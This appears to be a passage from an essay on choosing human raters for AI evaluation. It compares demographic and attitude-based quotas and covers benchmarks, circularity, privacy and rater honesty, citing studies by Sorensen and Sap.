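Good benchmarks are hard to find. Censuses don't record attitudes, so the figures have to come from surveys, preferably of people recruited at random. A developer with users in many countries would need a benchmark for each country.

Someone also has to decide which attitudes, and therefore which disagreements, the panel must reflect. This is difficult for racist beliefs, which were the strongest predictor of how people rated anti-Black posts. Matching the population on these beliefs would mean including people with strong racist beliefs in proportion to their numbers. That is appropriate if the developer wants to know what share of the public finds a post offensive, but it makes little sense if the aim is to find out whether the post would hurt Black readers. A developer who sets quotas for attitudes has to make this choice openly, whereas a demographic quota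 leaves the mix of racist beliefs to chance.

Attitude quotas can also be circular. If a developer sets a quota using the question "Should chatbots refuse to joke about religion?", the panel's answer on that subject will mostly repeat the survey that supplied the quota. An attitude quota is useful only if it also improves answers to prompts that no survey has covered. A developer could test this by leaving some survey questions out when setting the quota, then checking whether the quota brings the panel's answers to those questions closer to the public's.

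Attitudes also change faster than most traits, and the rating work may change them. Raters who spend weeks reading abusive posts, for instance, may change their minds about what counts as abuse. A developer would need to remeasure attitudes from time to time and update the benchmark.

Choosing raters by their attitudes also raises privacy concerns, because many people would tell an employer their age but not what they think about race or religion. With value profiles, the developer can infer beliefs that a rater never agreed to disclose. These inferences may also be wrong, since different values can lead to the same ratings and the researchers' instructions allow the model to speculate. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people write or correct their own profiles. They also argue that it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse on reflection than by groups they did not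 choose to join. That argument supports only profiles that people have seen and approved.

Finally, raters can lie about their attitudes, as volunteers for assemblies can. A profile inferred from dozens of ratings is harder to fake than an answer to one question, but a determined rater could still fake one by rating insincerely throughout the trial.

### Matching the method to the purpose

Demographic and attitude-based selection are good for different things, and a developer can combine them.

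| Purpose | Demographic selection | Attitude-based selection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating how much of the public approves of an answer | Corrects bias only as far as traits track opinion, but has reliable benchmarks | Can correct much more if the attitude bears on the question and the benchmark is sound | Usually the best choice if good benchmarks exist for both |
| Checking whether an answer harms a particular group | Essential, because the developer needs that group's own ratings | Can't replace members of the group | Also shows how far the group's members disagree |
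| Collecting arguments for rating instructions | Brings in different experiences but may miss some outlooks | Can include every known outlook, even rare ones | Includes both, if members can discuss them |
| Predicting one rater's judgments | Weak | Much better for opinions and toxicity, especially with past ratings | Sometimes a further gain, mainly on political opinions |
| Showing outsiders that the panel is balanced | Easy to check against a census | Harder to check, but answers the charge of political bias | Most convincing, if raters' privacy allows it |

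Setting a quota for every combination of attitude and demographic trait would multiply the number of quotas, but a developer can instead set separate quotas for attitudes or weight raters by attitude after recruitment.

In their second study, Sap and colleagues combined race and politics by assigning each post to two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters. But the design did not account for political differences among Black raters. Black raters also supplied a third of the ratings, far more than their share of the population, so a developer estimating the whole public's view would have to give their ratings less weight.
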